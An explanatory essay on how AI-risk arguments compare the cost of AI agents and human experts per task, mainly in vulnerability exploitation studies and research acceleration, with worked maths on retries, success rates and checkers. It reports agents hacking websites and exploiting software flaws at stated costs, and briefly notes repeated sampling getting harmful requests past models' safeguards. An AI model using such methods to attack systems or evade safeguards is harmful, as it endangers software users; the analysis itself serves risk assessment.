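# Comparing the cost of AI agents and people per task in arguments about risk

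## What cost-per-task comparisons claim, and the risk arguments built on them

A cost-per-task comparison compares what an AI system and a person would each cost for the same piece of work. Businesses use these comparisons to decide what to automate. The comparisons also appear in writing about AI risk, mainly in two fields. In computer security, the argument is that AI can do part of an attacker's work for less than a skilled person would charge, so there will be more attacks. In AI development, the argument is that AI can do part of a researcher's work for less than a researcher's pay, so research will go faster, including research on AI itself, and safety measures may not keep up. Both arguments start from a ratio between two prices, which is far from enough to establish their conclusions on its own.

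### Agents, tokens and the bill for one attempt

The AI systems in these comparisons are mostly agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots, run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and some memory of what it has done so far. At each step the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next command. The loop stops when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps or spending. A scaffold can be small. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an early test of agents on publicly known security flaws, used an agent whose entire code was 91 lines around an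 existing model.

Providers of language models charge by the token. Tokens are the word pieces into which software cuts text before a model reads it: a short common word is usually one token, a long or rare one several. The token price is the charge per million tokens, and it normally comes as two prices, a lower one for tokens the model reads and a higher one for tokens it writes. An attempt, or run, is one try by an agent at a task, successful or not. Its cost is a simple sum:

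cost per attempt = (tokens read × price for reading) + (tokens written × price for writing) + tools and computing

Fang and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the token cost of an average attempt. The model they used, OpenAI's GPT-4, read about 347,000 tokens per attempt and wrote about 1,700. At the time, it cost $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so reading cost $3.47 and writing 5 cents, or $3.52 in total. The model and prices are old, but providers still charge by the token, with separate rates for reading and writing.

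Reading made up nearly all of that bill, partly because the tools returned whole web pages and long terminal logs. More generally, a model keeps nothing between steps, so the scaffold usually resends the record of the attempt so far at each step. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 210,000 over twenty steps. Over forty steps the total is 820,000, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the reading. Many providers discount repeated text, which makes the bill grow more slowly. Newer models often write long stretches of reasoning before they act, and providers charge for these as written tokens, so writing makes up a larger share of the bill.

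Tools and computing can be a trivial part of a task's cost or the largest part. A web search costs very little, but a research idea that needs a day on expensive chips may cost far more than the tokens used to propose it. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recommends that spending include all costs, including the cost of running experiments. Published figures often include less. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that a model had used under £150 in tokens to find a fault that let an ordinary user of a computer system reach other users' data. The whole project used under £1,000 in tokens. A reader could quote either figure as the cost of the finding, but both leave out the time of AISI's engineers.

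How often attempts succeed is a separate measurement, which researchers usually make with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The agent tries each task, often several times, and its success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task correctly. The checker that applies the scoring rule may be a test program, a crash detector, another model or a person. The agent is compared with a human baseline, which is the measured or assumed time, cost and quality of a person doing the same task. Human baselines are also used outside cost comparisons. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

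The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An agent's attempt at a task costs $4 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a person does the task in an hour for $100. Before accounting for the agent's failed attempts, the person costs 25 times as much as the agent.

### The argument in seven premises

To get from a figure like that to a conclusion about the world, one has to accept most or all of the following:

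1. An attempt by an agent costs some amount, c.
2. An attempt succeeds at some rate, p.
3. Someone or something can recognise the successes cheaply.
4. Little human time remains in the work.
5. A person costs more for the same result.
6. Prices will keep falling.
7. The cost of this task limits how many attacks people make, or how fast research goes.

Premises 1 to 4 together determine the cost of a correct result when an agent does the work. Premise 5 compares that cost with a person's, and premise 6 extends the comparison into the future. Premise 7 differs from the others because it concerns the world around the task. Published arguments can cover it only briefly. Fang and colleagues, for example, compared their agent's cost with an expert's pay, then added that agents, unlike human labour, are trivial to scale up.

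The conclusion about attacks is that there will be more of them, or that people who could not mount them before now will. It needs premises 1 to 4, because an attacker who cannot tell a working result from a broken one, or who has to supervise the agent all day, saves much less than the token bill alone would indicate. It also needs premise 7, since an attack involves other work, such as choosing victims and turning access into money, and that work may already limit the number of attacks. Whether it needs premise 5 depends on the attacker. An attacker who has the skill, or could hire someone who does, will compare the agent's cost with a person's. Other attackers have no human price to compare, and will care only whether the agent costs less than the attack brings in.

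The conclusion about research is that a laboratory will reach its results sooner. Premise 5 matters more here, because laboratories already employ people to do this work and can usually recruit others. An agent that costs more than a researcher for the same result adds little unless researchers are hard to find or slow to start. Premise 3 is also harder to satisfy, since in much research nobody knows the right answer in advance. Premise 7 must hold in a stricter form, in which the task is the one the project is waiting for. If a team is waiting for an experiment to finish, cheaper programming does not produce the result any sooner. A lower price speeds research up only if the laboratory spends the saving on more work in parallel, or if the agent is also quicker.

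Neither conclusion needs premise 6 when applied to the present. Forecasts can depend heavily on it, because someone who grants that agents cost more than people today can still reach either conclusion for a later year by assuming that prices fall far enough.

Strength in one of the first six premises can partly offset weakness in another. For example, a low success rate matters less if attempts are very cheap, and some hours of human supervision matter less if having a person do the whole task is very expensive. None of the six can make up for a failure of premise 7. If the cost of a task does not limit attacks or research, making the task free would not change the number of attacks or the pace of research.

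### Cheaper, worth using, newly possible

Saying that AI makes a task "cheap" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Let A be the full cost of a correct result from an agent, H the full cost of the same result from a person, and V what the result is worth to whoever wants it.

- The agent is cheaper than a person: A < H.
- The agent is cheap enough to be worth using: A < V.
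- The agent makes possible what no one would have paid a person to do: A < V < H.

The claim that an agent is cheaper than a person is about substitution. METR measures this with human-relative cost, which is the spending a person needs to reach a given score divided by the spending an agent needs to reach the same score. METR notes that this ratio varies with the score chosen unless the human and agent curves, which plot score against spending, differ by a constant factor. On most tasks today, METR judges, agents' scores level off sooner than people's as spending rises. An agent can then have a large cost advantage at a modest score and none at a high one. The claim also doesn't take V into account. If the result in the running example is worth $1 to everybody, nobody will buy it from an agent either, since a single attempt costs $4.

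Whether an agent is worth using doesn't depend on what a person would charge for the same work. An agent could cost more than a person and still be worth the money because no qualified person is available, or because the work is a crime and qualified people refuse to do it. METR also has a measure for this case, which compares the agent's score with the money spent to get it, without a human baseline.

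The claim that agents make new work possible is the one most closely tied to volume. If a person charges $100 for a task and the result is worth $500, people were already paying for it, and a cheaper agent mainly changes who does the work and who keeps the difference. If the result is worth only $60, nobody was hiring a person to produce it, so an agent whose full cost is below $60 adds work that would not otherwise have been done. A forecast of many more attacks depends largely on there being a great many targets of this second kind, each worth something to a criminal but less than the cost of an expert's time. The same reasoning applies to defence. AISI's engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to find the fault their model found, which suggests that an organisation would not ordinarily have commissioned such a search. This remains only a suggestion without a price for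 a human search deep enough to find the same fault.

Scarcity is an extreme version of this case. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that new models were becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise". For a criminal who cannot find an expert, H is in effect infinite, and a comparison with an expert's hourly rate misses that he gains access to the expertise. The model's price matters only in determining whether he can afford it.

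### Cost in official risk assessments

All of these claims appear in the documents that companies and governments use to judge AI risk, though seldom with a figure. The most explicit mention of cost is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which abilities of a model call for safeguards. Before OpenAI tracks a category of risk, it requires, among other things, that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Under this wording, a fall in cost alone can make a harm net new. For example, a harm that only a rich organisation could cause in 2021 would qualify if AI brought it within a small group's budget.

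OpenAI's threshold for a High level of cyber capability comes closer to premise 7. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating operations from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. The definition contains no price, but it assumes that the automated work was the bottleneck, which a cost comparison cannot establish. In May 2026, to meet legal requirements, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in addition to the older document. The new framework keeps the bottleneck test and specifies small organisations as the ones that gain. OpenAI has applied the threshold cautiously. According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, an article on how AI lowers the cost of attacks, the company placed GPT-5.3-Codex at the High level without waiting for definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack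 from end to end.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes cost in a threshold for AI research. The threshold covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". This is a weaker condition than premise 5, since the agent need only match the team's cost. Presumably the reasoning is that, at equal cost, a company could expand its research by buying computing instead of recruiting. The threshold also requires a fuller account of costs than most published comparisons give, because "all-inclusive" costs cover more than the price of tokens.

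Other thresholds are defined by outcomes rather than price. Google DeepMind has a separate level for models whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes the case where, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These tests don't require inferring the pace of progress from price, but they give a warning only once the acceleration has begun. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also leaves out cost, and depends on whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

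Security agencies tend to write about volume and speed. In a joint statement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) referred to the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, more by improving existing methods than by creating new ones. It expected most groups other than the most capable states to rely on commercial and open-source models, which makes market prices relevant to those groups. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, mentioned price directly when he warned that frontier AI will make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, as Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reported.

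Of the available guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, leaves the most room for an actual cost figure. It advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources a successful attack requires, and to distinguish between attackers, from novices to the most advanced groups. On that approach, the same fall in price could matter a great deal for a small criminal group and hardly at all for a state service that already employs experts.

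## Adjusting the cost of an attempt for the success rate

In the running example an attempt costs $4, but nine attempts in ten fail, and whoever wants the result pays for the failures as well. The usual correction is to divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and N the average number of attempts needed for one success. One attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is then back at the start and needs another N attempts on average:

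N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p

If an attempt costs c on average, the expected spending on one correct result is

cost per success = c / p

In the running example, the average cost per success is $4 / 0.1 = $40. The person, at $100, therefore costs 2.5 times as much as the agent, rather than 25 times. Because $40 is an average, a single buyer can spend much more. The first ten attempts all fail about 35% of the time, and about 7% of the time a buyer spends $100 on 25 attempts without a success.

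The derivation assumes that a failure leaves the buyer "back at the start", so each new attempt must have the same chance of success however many have failed before it. The buyer must also be able to recognise a success immediately and at no cost, which an imperfect checker would prevent. Finally, c must be the average cost of all attempts, because failed ones often run longer. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of agents reproducing known flaws in the Linux kernel, successful runs cost about $2.50 on average, but the average over all cases was $4.00 in one configuration and $4.70 in another. Using only the cost of successful runs would understate the cost per success by roughly 40%.

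### Cost-of-pass and the human fallback

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) named this quantity in *Cost-of-Pass*. For one model on one problem, cost-of-pass is the average cost of an attempt divided by the model's chance of solving the problem. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass. Their frontier is the lowest cost-of-pass available for the problem from any model or from a human expert. They assume that the expert always succeeds, so the expert's cost is a wage multiplied by the time taken, and the frontier is always finite.

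The team ran ten models from 2024 and early 2025 eight times on each question in six sets. Models made the expert unnecessary on two of the sets, two-digit addition and BBQ, which consists of short questions about social stereotypes. Answering a BBQ question cost about 0.6 cents with GPT-4o available, compared with 10 cents for a person. The other four sets were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Models brought the average cost far below the expert's on all four, but each set had at least one problem that no model solved, so the expert was still needed.

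A few problems that a model never solves can greatly raise the average cost. For AIME, Erol and colleagues put a human expert's cost at up to $20 a problem. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 2 cents a run and was right 77% of the time, so dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives about 3 cents per correct answer. With the expert as fallback, the average cost was $2.03. Nearly all of that is the expert's cost, which is consistent with o3-mini failing three of the 30 problems in all eight runs.

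Savings were smaller in the one test that used agents, a set of 16 customer-service tasks for which the team put the cost of a human worker at $2.06 per task. Using the best single model lowered the average cost to $1.22. Current models would do better on all of these tests, so the expert would have fewer problems to solve, but the method would stay the same.

A weakness of the formula c/p is that it adds no cost for a wrong answer, so random guessing can score well because it is cheap and sometimes right. The team demonstrated this by telling a small model to guess at random on the multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real contender.

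### Three hacking papers from 2024

A group at the University of Illinois also divided the cost of an attempt by the success rate in three papers on hacking, all using GPT-4. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 flaws in test websites the group had built. The paper on publicly known flaws, by Fang and colleagues, used 15 flaws in real software and gave the agent a description of each. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) withheld the description, so a team of agents had to find each of 14 flaws before exploiting it.

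| Task | Source | Flaws | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test websites | Fang and colleagues | 15 | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | about $80 |
| Known flaws | Fang and colleagues | 15 | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $25 |
| Unknown flaws | Zhu and colleagues | 14 | $4.39 | 18% | $24.40 | $75 |

The researchers measured the success rates over five attempts at each flaw. They also measured the token costs, though the $4.19 for websites is the average of only five runs. The human costs are all based on assumptions. In all three papers, the researchers assumed that a security expert costs $50 an hour. For websites they allowed five tries of 20 minutes, a time they estimated after doing several of the hacks by hand, and for the other two papers they allowed 30 and 90 minutes. Nobody timed an expert or checked how often one would fail. The researchers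 acknowledged this and called the website estimates "rough approximations".

The samples are too small to estimate the cost per success to the cent. An agent that succeeds in 30 of 75 attempts, as in the known-flaw paper, could plausibly have a true success rate between 29% and 51%, which would put the cost per success between about $7 and $12. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats 75 attempts at 15 flaws as attempts at 75 different flaws.

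The figures also apply only to flaws that the researchers already knew to exist. When Fang and colleagues tried their website agent on about 50 real sites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, it found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. At $4.19 a site, finding it cost about $210. A person would also have found nothing on most of those sites, so $80 is no longer the right comparison either. The known-flaw agent exploited only one of its 15 flaws without the description. It took nearly as many steps per attempt as before, so five attempts at each flaw would have cost about $260 in total for that one exploit.

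Zhu and colleagues also tried open models, including Llama 3.1 405B at $0.30 an attempt, less than a tenth of GPT-4's cost. None succeeded, so the paper lists their cost per success as "N/A".

### What newer cyber results have done to the figures

Studies from 2026 have made these dollar amounts obsolete, but they don't provide a single lower figure to replace them. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system that generates a test application for each known flaw and then attacks it, at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw over 603 flaws. The system at least triggered the flaw in 409 cases, or $2.21 per success, but fully compromised the application in only 33, or about $27 per success. Either figure could be presented as the cost of a successful attack, though the second is about twelve times the first.

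*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), a study of packages for the Node.js programming platform, reports an even lower cost, which can be stated in three ways. The tool cost 8.9 cents per package examined, 8.4 cents on average for the packages it exploited, and 5.0 cents per valid exploit. The 8.4-cent figure leaves out spending on packages the tool failed to exploit, while the 5.0-cent figure includes it but counts several exploits of one package as separate successes.

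On harder tasks the cost per success is far above the 2024 figures. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) compares systems on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 cases. GPT-5.5 spent $35.43 a case and produced 129 working exploits, or about $239 each. The study's own system, running the open model GLM-5.3, spent $20.91 a case and produced 157, or about $116 each. With the older GLM-5.2 the cost was about $53. (The study reports successes per $1,000, which is the cost per success turned upside down.)

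The costs range from 5 cents to $239, largely because the agents had to do different things and the researchers counted different things as success. We can't infer a trend since 2024 from these numbers, because no two of the studies used the same tasks. Anyone who quotes $8.80 or $2.21 as the cost of hacking something has to show that the attack they are worried about resembles the task behind the figure.

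### One average rate for unequal tasks

Dividing one average cost by one average success rate treats every task as equally hard. Suppose half the tasks in the running example succeed at 19% and half at 1%. The average rate is still 10%, so the pooled cost per success is still $40. But an easier task costs $4/0.19, or about $21, to get done, and a harder one costs $4/0.01, or $400. The average cost of getting a task done is therefore about $210, more than twice what the person charges. If the two rates are 20% and 0%, the pooled cost is again $40, but half the tasks cost $20 each and the agent can't complete the other half at any cost.

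The pooled figure is the correct cost per success for a buyer who doesn't care which tasks succeed. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) analysed such a buyer in *More Bang for the Buck*, with many problems of unknown difficulty and one budget. They proved that the best policy for independent attempts is to move to another problem after every failure, and that in a very large pool the number of attempts per success is then one divided by the average success rate. In the running example, that is ten attempts, or $40, per success.

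So the right figure depends on whether the buyer needs a particular task to succeed. A criminal who would be happy with any of ten thousand similar targets pays close to the pooled cost. A criminal who wants a particular company's data, or a laboratory that needs one particular result, pays the cost for that task, which may be $21, $400 or infinite. Even a buyer who would accept any success pays more for each one as the easy tasks run out. With 100 tasks split evenly between success rates of 19% and 1%, successes cost $40 each on the first pass, but after ten passes through the unsolved tasks the next one costs about $128.

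The websites paper gives a success rate for each flaw, so we can break down its average by flaw. For simplicity, we assume that every attempt cost $4.19, although successful attempts took between 5 and 48 tool calls.

| Successes in five attempts | Number of flaws | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | $4.19 |
| 4 | 3 | $5.24 |
| 3 | 1 | $6.98 |
| 2 | 2 | $10.47 |
| 1 | 3 | $20.95 |
| 0 | 4 | none |

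The average is about $10.40 over the 11 flaws that the agent exploited at least once, close to the published $9.81. The agent never exploited the other four, which the pooled figure doesn't show. If those four go to the expert at the paper's own $80 each, following the approach of Erol and colleagues, the average across all 15 is about $29 per flaw. That is still well below $80, but the cost advantage shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold. This calculation also assumes that somebody knows in advance which four flaws to give to the expert.

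Nobody can make such a table for the known-flaw paper, because Fang and colleagues list only the average number of steps for each flaw. They do report that the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts. A 40% success rate over 75 attempts means 30 successes, all on those 13 flaws. However the successes are distributed, the cost per success averaged across the 13 flaws is between about $8 and $13 if every attempt costs the same. The comparison with $25 therefore still holds for those flaws, to the extent that the $25 figure is reliable. The paper gives no evidence that the agent could exploit the other two, however much was spent on attempts.

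### Why later retries are worth less

Each failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. In the 19% and 1% example, an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on its first attempt at a task chosen at random. That chance falls to 9.1% after one failure and 3.1% after ten. The agent and the tasks haven't changed, and the attempts on any given task are independent. Almost all buyers see the failures as correlated only because they don't know how hard the task is.

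The hacking papers allow a rough test of this. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the website agent's success rate of 42.7% per attempt would have led to at least one success in five attempts on 94% of flaws. The actual share was 73%. For unknown flaws, the predicted share is 63%, and Zhu and colleagues observed 42%. For known flaws, the predicted share is 92% and the observed share was 87%, a gap of less than one flaw, which could easily be chance. But the two failures on known flaws had causes that a retry would probably not remove. One program had an interface that the agent couldn't navigate, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with instructions in English.

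Studies of repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times, show the effect on a larger scale. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) ran an agent up to 250 times on each of 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. If every attempt at every issue had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 58%. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%, and 250 attempts solved 56%.

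Each attempt cost $0.0072. Assuming the agent makes every attempt even after one succeeds, the first attempt at every issue cost about 4.5 cents per issue solved, attempts two to five cost about 21 cents per additional issue solved, and attempts six to 250 cost about $6.70. That last group cost about 150 times as much per success as the first attempt, whereas c/p would give a constant cost. Even so, five attempts with this cheap model solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the total cost.

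Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of such curves. On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to get past models' safeguards. Averaged over a whole benchmark, however, the share of failures usually shrinks only as a power of k, roughly k^(−α), because a minority of problems have success rates very close to zero. One model complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts sampled. It had no group of near-impossible cases, and its curve did not follow a power law.

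*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that under a power law with exponent α, each halving of the share of unsolved problems requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α). Meir and colleagues measured α at 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems, so each halving multiplies the number of attempts by nearly eight. They also showed that when α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even if every problem is solvable. A buyer who finishes each problem before starting the next therefore gets less and less for each extra dollar. Using the SWE-bench Lite data, they found that moving on after each failure solved the same share of issues at between 1/18 and 1/38 of the cost of finishing each one first.

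In practice, a very low success rate is hard to distinguish from zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on searching software for flaws, notes that a task with a tiny positive success rate can require more attempts than any real budget allows, even though unlimited retries would eventually succeed. On competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while no model in the older Pythia family solved any, even with 10,000 attempts.

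The discussion so far assumes that attempts carry nothing over from earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes on its failures could in principle do better on its second attempt than on its first, and c/p would then overstate the cost. There is little evidence that this happens. In preliminary experiments by Meir and colleagues, showing a model its previous wrong answer worked less well than moving on to another problem.

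### What a paper has to report

Dividing the cost of an attempt (c) by the success rate (p) is valid for a single task, or for a buyer who has a large pool of tasks and doesn't mind which ones succeed. In other cases, readers need the success rate for each task, and ideally the average cost of an attempt at that task. A benchmark average of 10% could mean that every task succeeds 10% of the time, or that half the tasks are impossible and the rest succeed 20% of the time on average.

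They also need the number of attempts per task, because five attempts are too few to show that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks with no successes in the websites paper may be ones the agent could do for $21. Breaking results down by type of task makes the samples even smaller. *CyberBinGym* (2026), another exploitation benchmark, has a group of only six tasks, in which one more success would raise the rate by 16.7 percentage points.

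A spending cap affects both the cost of an attempt (c) and the success rate (p). In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in the business rules of software, the main test stopped each attempt at $5 or 20 minutes. A follow-up on ten tasks with a larger budget produced eight successes in 139 attempts. Five of them finished within the old limits and three exceeded both, so the old limits would have cut the success rate from 5.8% to 3.6%. Another 21 planned attempts never ran properly because the models refused or the provider blocked them, and the study rightly lists these separately. The larger budget also let the 131 failures run longer, so the cost per success may have gone up or down. In *Patch-to-PoC*, a tighter cap would have saved money. A one-hour limit would have kept all 56 successes in one configuration and 45 of 47 in the other. In that second configuration,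 the longest failed run lasted five hours and the most expensive one cost $31.

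## Counting failed runs and the cost of recognising a success

Failed runs are easy to leave out of a cost figure, because whoever quotes the figure already knows which run succeeded. The best-known case dates from April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but Anthropic's team had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

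### One search, several prices

To pay only $50, a searcher would have to know beforehand which of the thousand runs would find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues warn that the number "only makes sense with full hindsight". It is also a poor guide to the price of an attempt, since a thousand runs for $20,000 comes to $20 each. Quoting $50 for the OpenBSD flaw is like quoting $4 for the $40 result in the running example, but the understatement is larger. The OpenBSD search cost about 400 times as much as the successful run, compared with ten times in the example.

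Someone who wants to find this particular flaw without knowing where it is has to pay for the whole search, which costs about $20,000. The expected cost could well be higher, because another thousand runs might miss the flaw. If a repeat of the search would find it half the time, the expected cost is $40,000. One search is not enough to tell whether the chance of finding it is nearer 10% or 100%.

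For a searcher who would accept any serious flaw in OpenBSD, the cost per success is the $20,000 divided by the number of serious flaws found. Carlini and colleagues call the 27-year-old flaw the most critical of the findings, but they don't say how many of the others were serious. The cost per serious flaw would be $20,000 if that was the only one, or $2,000 if there were ten.

The average finding was much cheaper, at roughly $270 to $540 if "several dozen" means between 36 and 72. This average is useful to a defender who plans to fix everything the search finds, but of little use to an attacker who needs one flaw of a particular kind.

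A searcher can save money by stopping early only if they have decided in advance what counts as a good enough find. If the flaw was equally likely to turn up in any of the thousand runs, someone who stopped on finding it would have spent about $10,000 on average. But a searcher who wants the worst flaw in the batch can't tell which one it is until they have seen the whole batch.

The choice of OpenBSD also involves hindsight, because it was one of many programs that Anthropic's team searched. The team also ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working attack. It did produce working attacks for someone who already has an account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues give no cost for these scans. At $20 each, three thousand scans would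 have cost $60,000 without giving a buyer a working network attack on Linux.

The definition of success matters as much here as in the benchmarks discussed earlier. In a separate test, the team ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-point scale. The model reached the two mildest grades in 595 runs and the most severe grade, complete control of the program, in ten. A buyer would therefore need about 12 runs per success if the mildest grades count, and about 700 if only complete control does.

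### FFmpeg, two exploits and the press

For FFmpeg, a software library that many services use to process video, Carlini and colleagues report only the cost of the whole search, about $10,000 for several hundred runs. The search found a 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones. They don't say what the run that found the old flaw cost, so there is no equivalent of the $50 to quote. They also judged that the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. A criminal who spent the same $10,000 might therefore have gained nothing, even though the search led to a number of repairs by FFmpeg's maintainers.

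The report later gives the costs of two working exploits for known flaws in Linux, one under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. Anthropic's team gave the model a list of 100 known flaws, from which it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The two costs are easy to misread in a different way because the team chose to describe the two successes that best showed what the model could do.

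The success rate was above 50%, so counting the failures less than doubles the cost per success, provided that failures cost no more than successes. This is a much smaller correction than for OpenBSD. The bigger uncertainty is whether the two exploits were typical. Showcases are probably harder than average, in which case the usual cost was lower, but without the other costs this is a guess. The 40 flaws were also a favourable selection from the original list, so for a buyer who needs an exploit for a given flaw on that list, the evidence supports only a success rate somewhat above 20 in 100. Both prices also exclude the cost of finding the flaws, which other people had already found and reported.

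Press coverage treated the OpenBSD figures unevenly. VentureBeat gave both the $20,000 and the $50 and made clear which was which. A blog post, *Claude Mythos*, put "The $50 Discovery" in its headline. *An AI Found a 27-Year-Old Bug That Every Human Missed*, published by Live in the Future, compared the $20 cost of a single run with a market price of $5 million for an exploit and concluded that costs had fallen 250,000-fold. Counting all thousand runs reduces that ratio to 250. The comparison is still between unlike things, because the OpenBSD flaw crashes a machine, while exploits that sell for millions usually give the buyer control of one.

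### Why retries need a checker

A thousand runs are worth paying for only if someone can pick out the few that succeeded. This was easy for much of Anthropic's search because the team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and existing tools detect these errors when they happen. If the detector finds no error when the program is tested for a reported flaw, the team can discard the model's report without reading it.

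The detector's record is very good. The team sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were genuine. With a sample of that size, up to about 2.6% of such reports could still be false, but the effect on cost would be negligible. The team had also found no false positives in the FFmpeg search.

A crash detector can confirm that an error exists, but not whether it matters. Anthropic therefore had another copy of the model judge whether each finding was real and interesting, and paid outside experts to review reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports and came within one level of it in 98%, so they disagreed with about 22 of the model's ratings, about four of them by more than one level.

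That is evidence that the model can sort its own findings, which would save a lot of expert time. But the 89% measures agreement about severity, not the false-positive rate. The team also sends its highest-rated findings for review first, so the figure may not hold for findings the model rated lower.

No comparable detector exists for logic bugs. In these, the program does exactly what its code specifies and doesn't crash, but the code permits something the designers meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password. Carlini and colleagues report many such bugs and acknowledge that they can't validate them with the same near-certainty. The cost of finding a logic bug therefore has to include the cost of deciding whether a finding is one, and they give no figure for this second cost.

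### An imperfect checker

The effect of a weaker checker is simple to calculate. As before, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let f be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output, and suppose that it accepts every correct one. Then

share of attempts accepted = p + (1 − p) × f

share of accepted outputs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The second formula follows from a model in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The model also allows the checker to reject correct outputs, which is a smaller problem than accepting wrong ones because the buyer can keep trying and pays only for the extra attempts.

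In the running example with f = 20%, a hundred attempts cost $400 and produce 10 correct outputs, all of which the checker accepts. They also produce 90 wrong outputs, of which the checker accepts 18. So it accepts 28% of attempts, and only 36% of those are correct.

A buyer who stops at the first accepted output spends about $14 on average ($4 / 0.28), compared with $40 in the previous calculation, but 64% of the time that output is wrong and the buyer doesn't know it. Anyone who computes the cost per success from a weak checker's verdicts also underestimates it, because false positives inflate the success rate.

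To be sure of a correct result, the buyer has to examine the accepted outputs more closely, and there are 2.8 of them for every correct one. If a perfect second check costs r per output, the cost per success is $40 + 2.8r. This equals the person's $100 when r is about $21, which pays for roughly 13 minutes of that person's time.

The problem gets worse quickly as successes become rarer. The table gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

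| Success rate per attempt | f = 20% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |

If one run in a thousand succeeds, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad outputs produces about ten false alarms for each real find. A search like the one on OpenBSD would need a nearly perfect checker if the target were a single rare flaw. The OpenBSD figures therefore may not apply to flaws that no crash detector can confirm.

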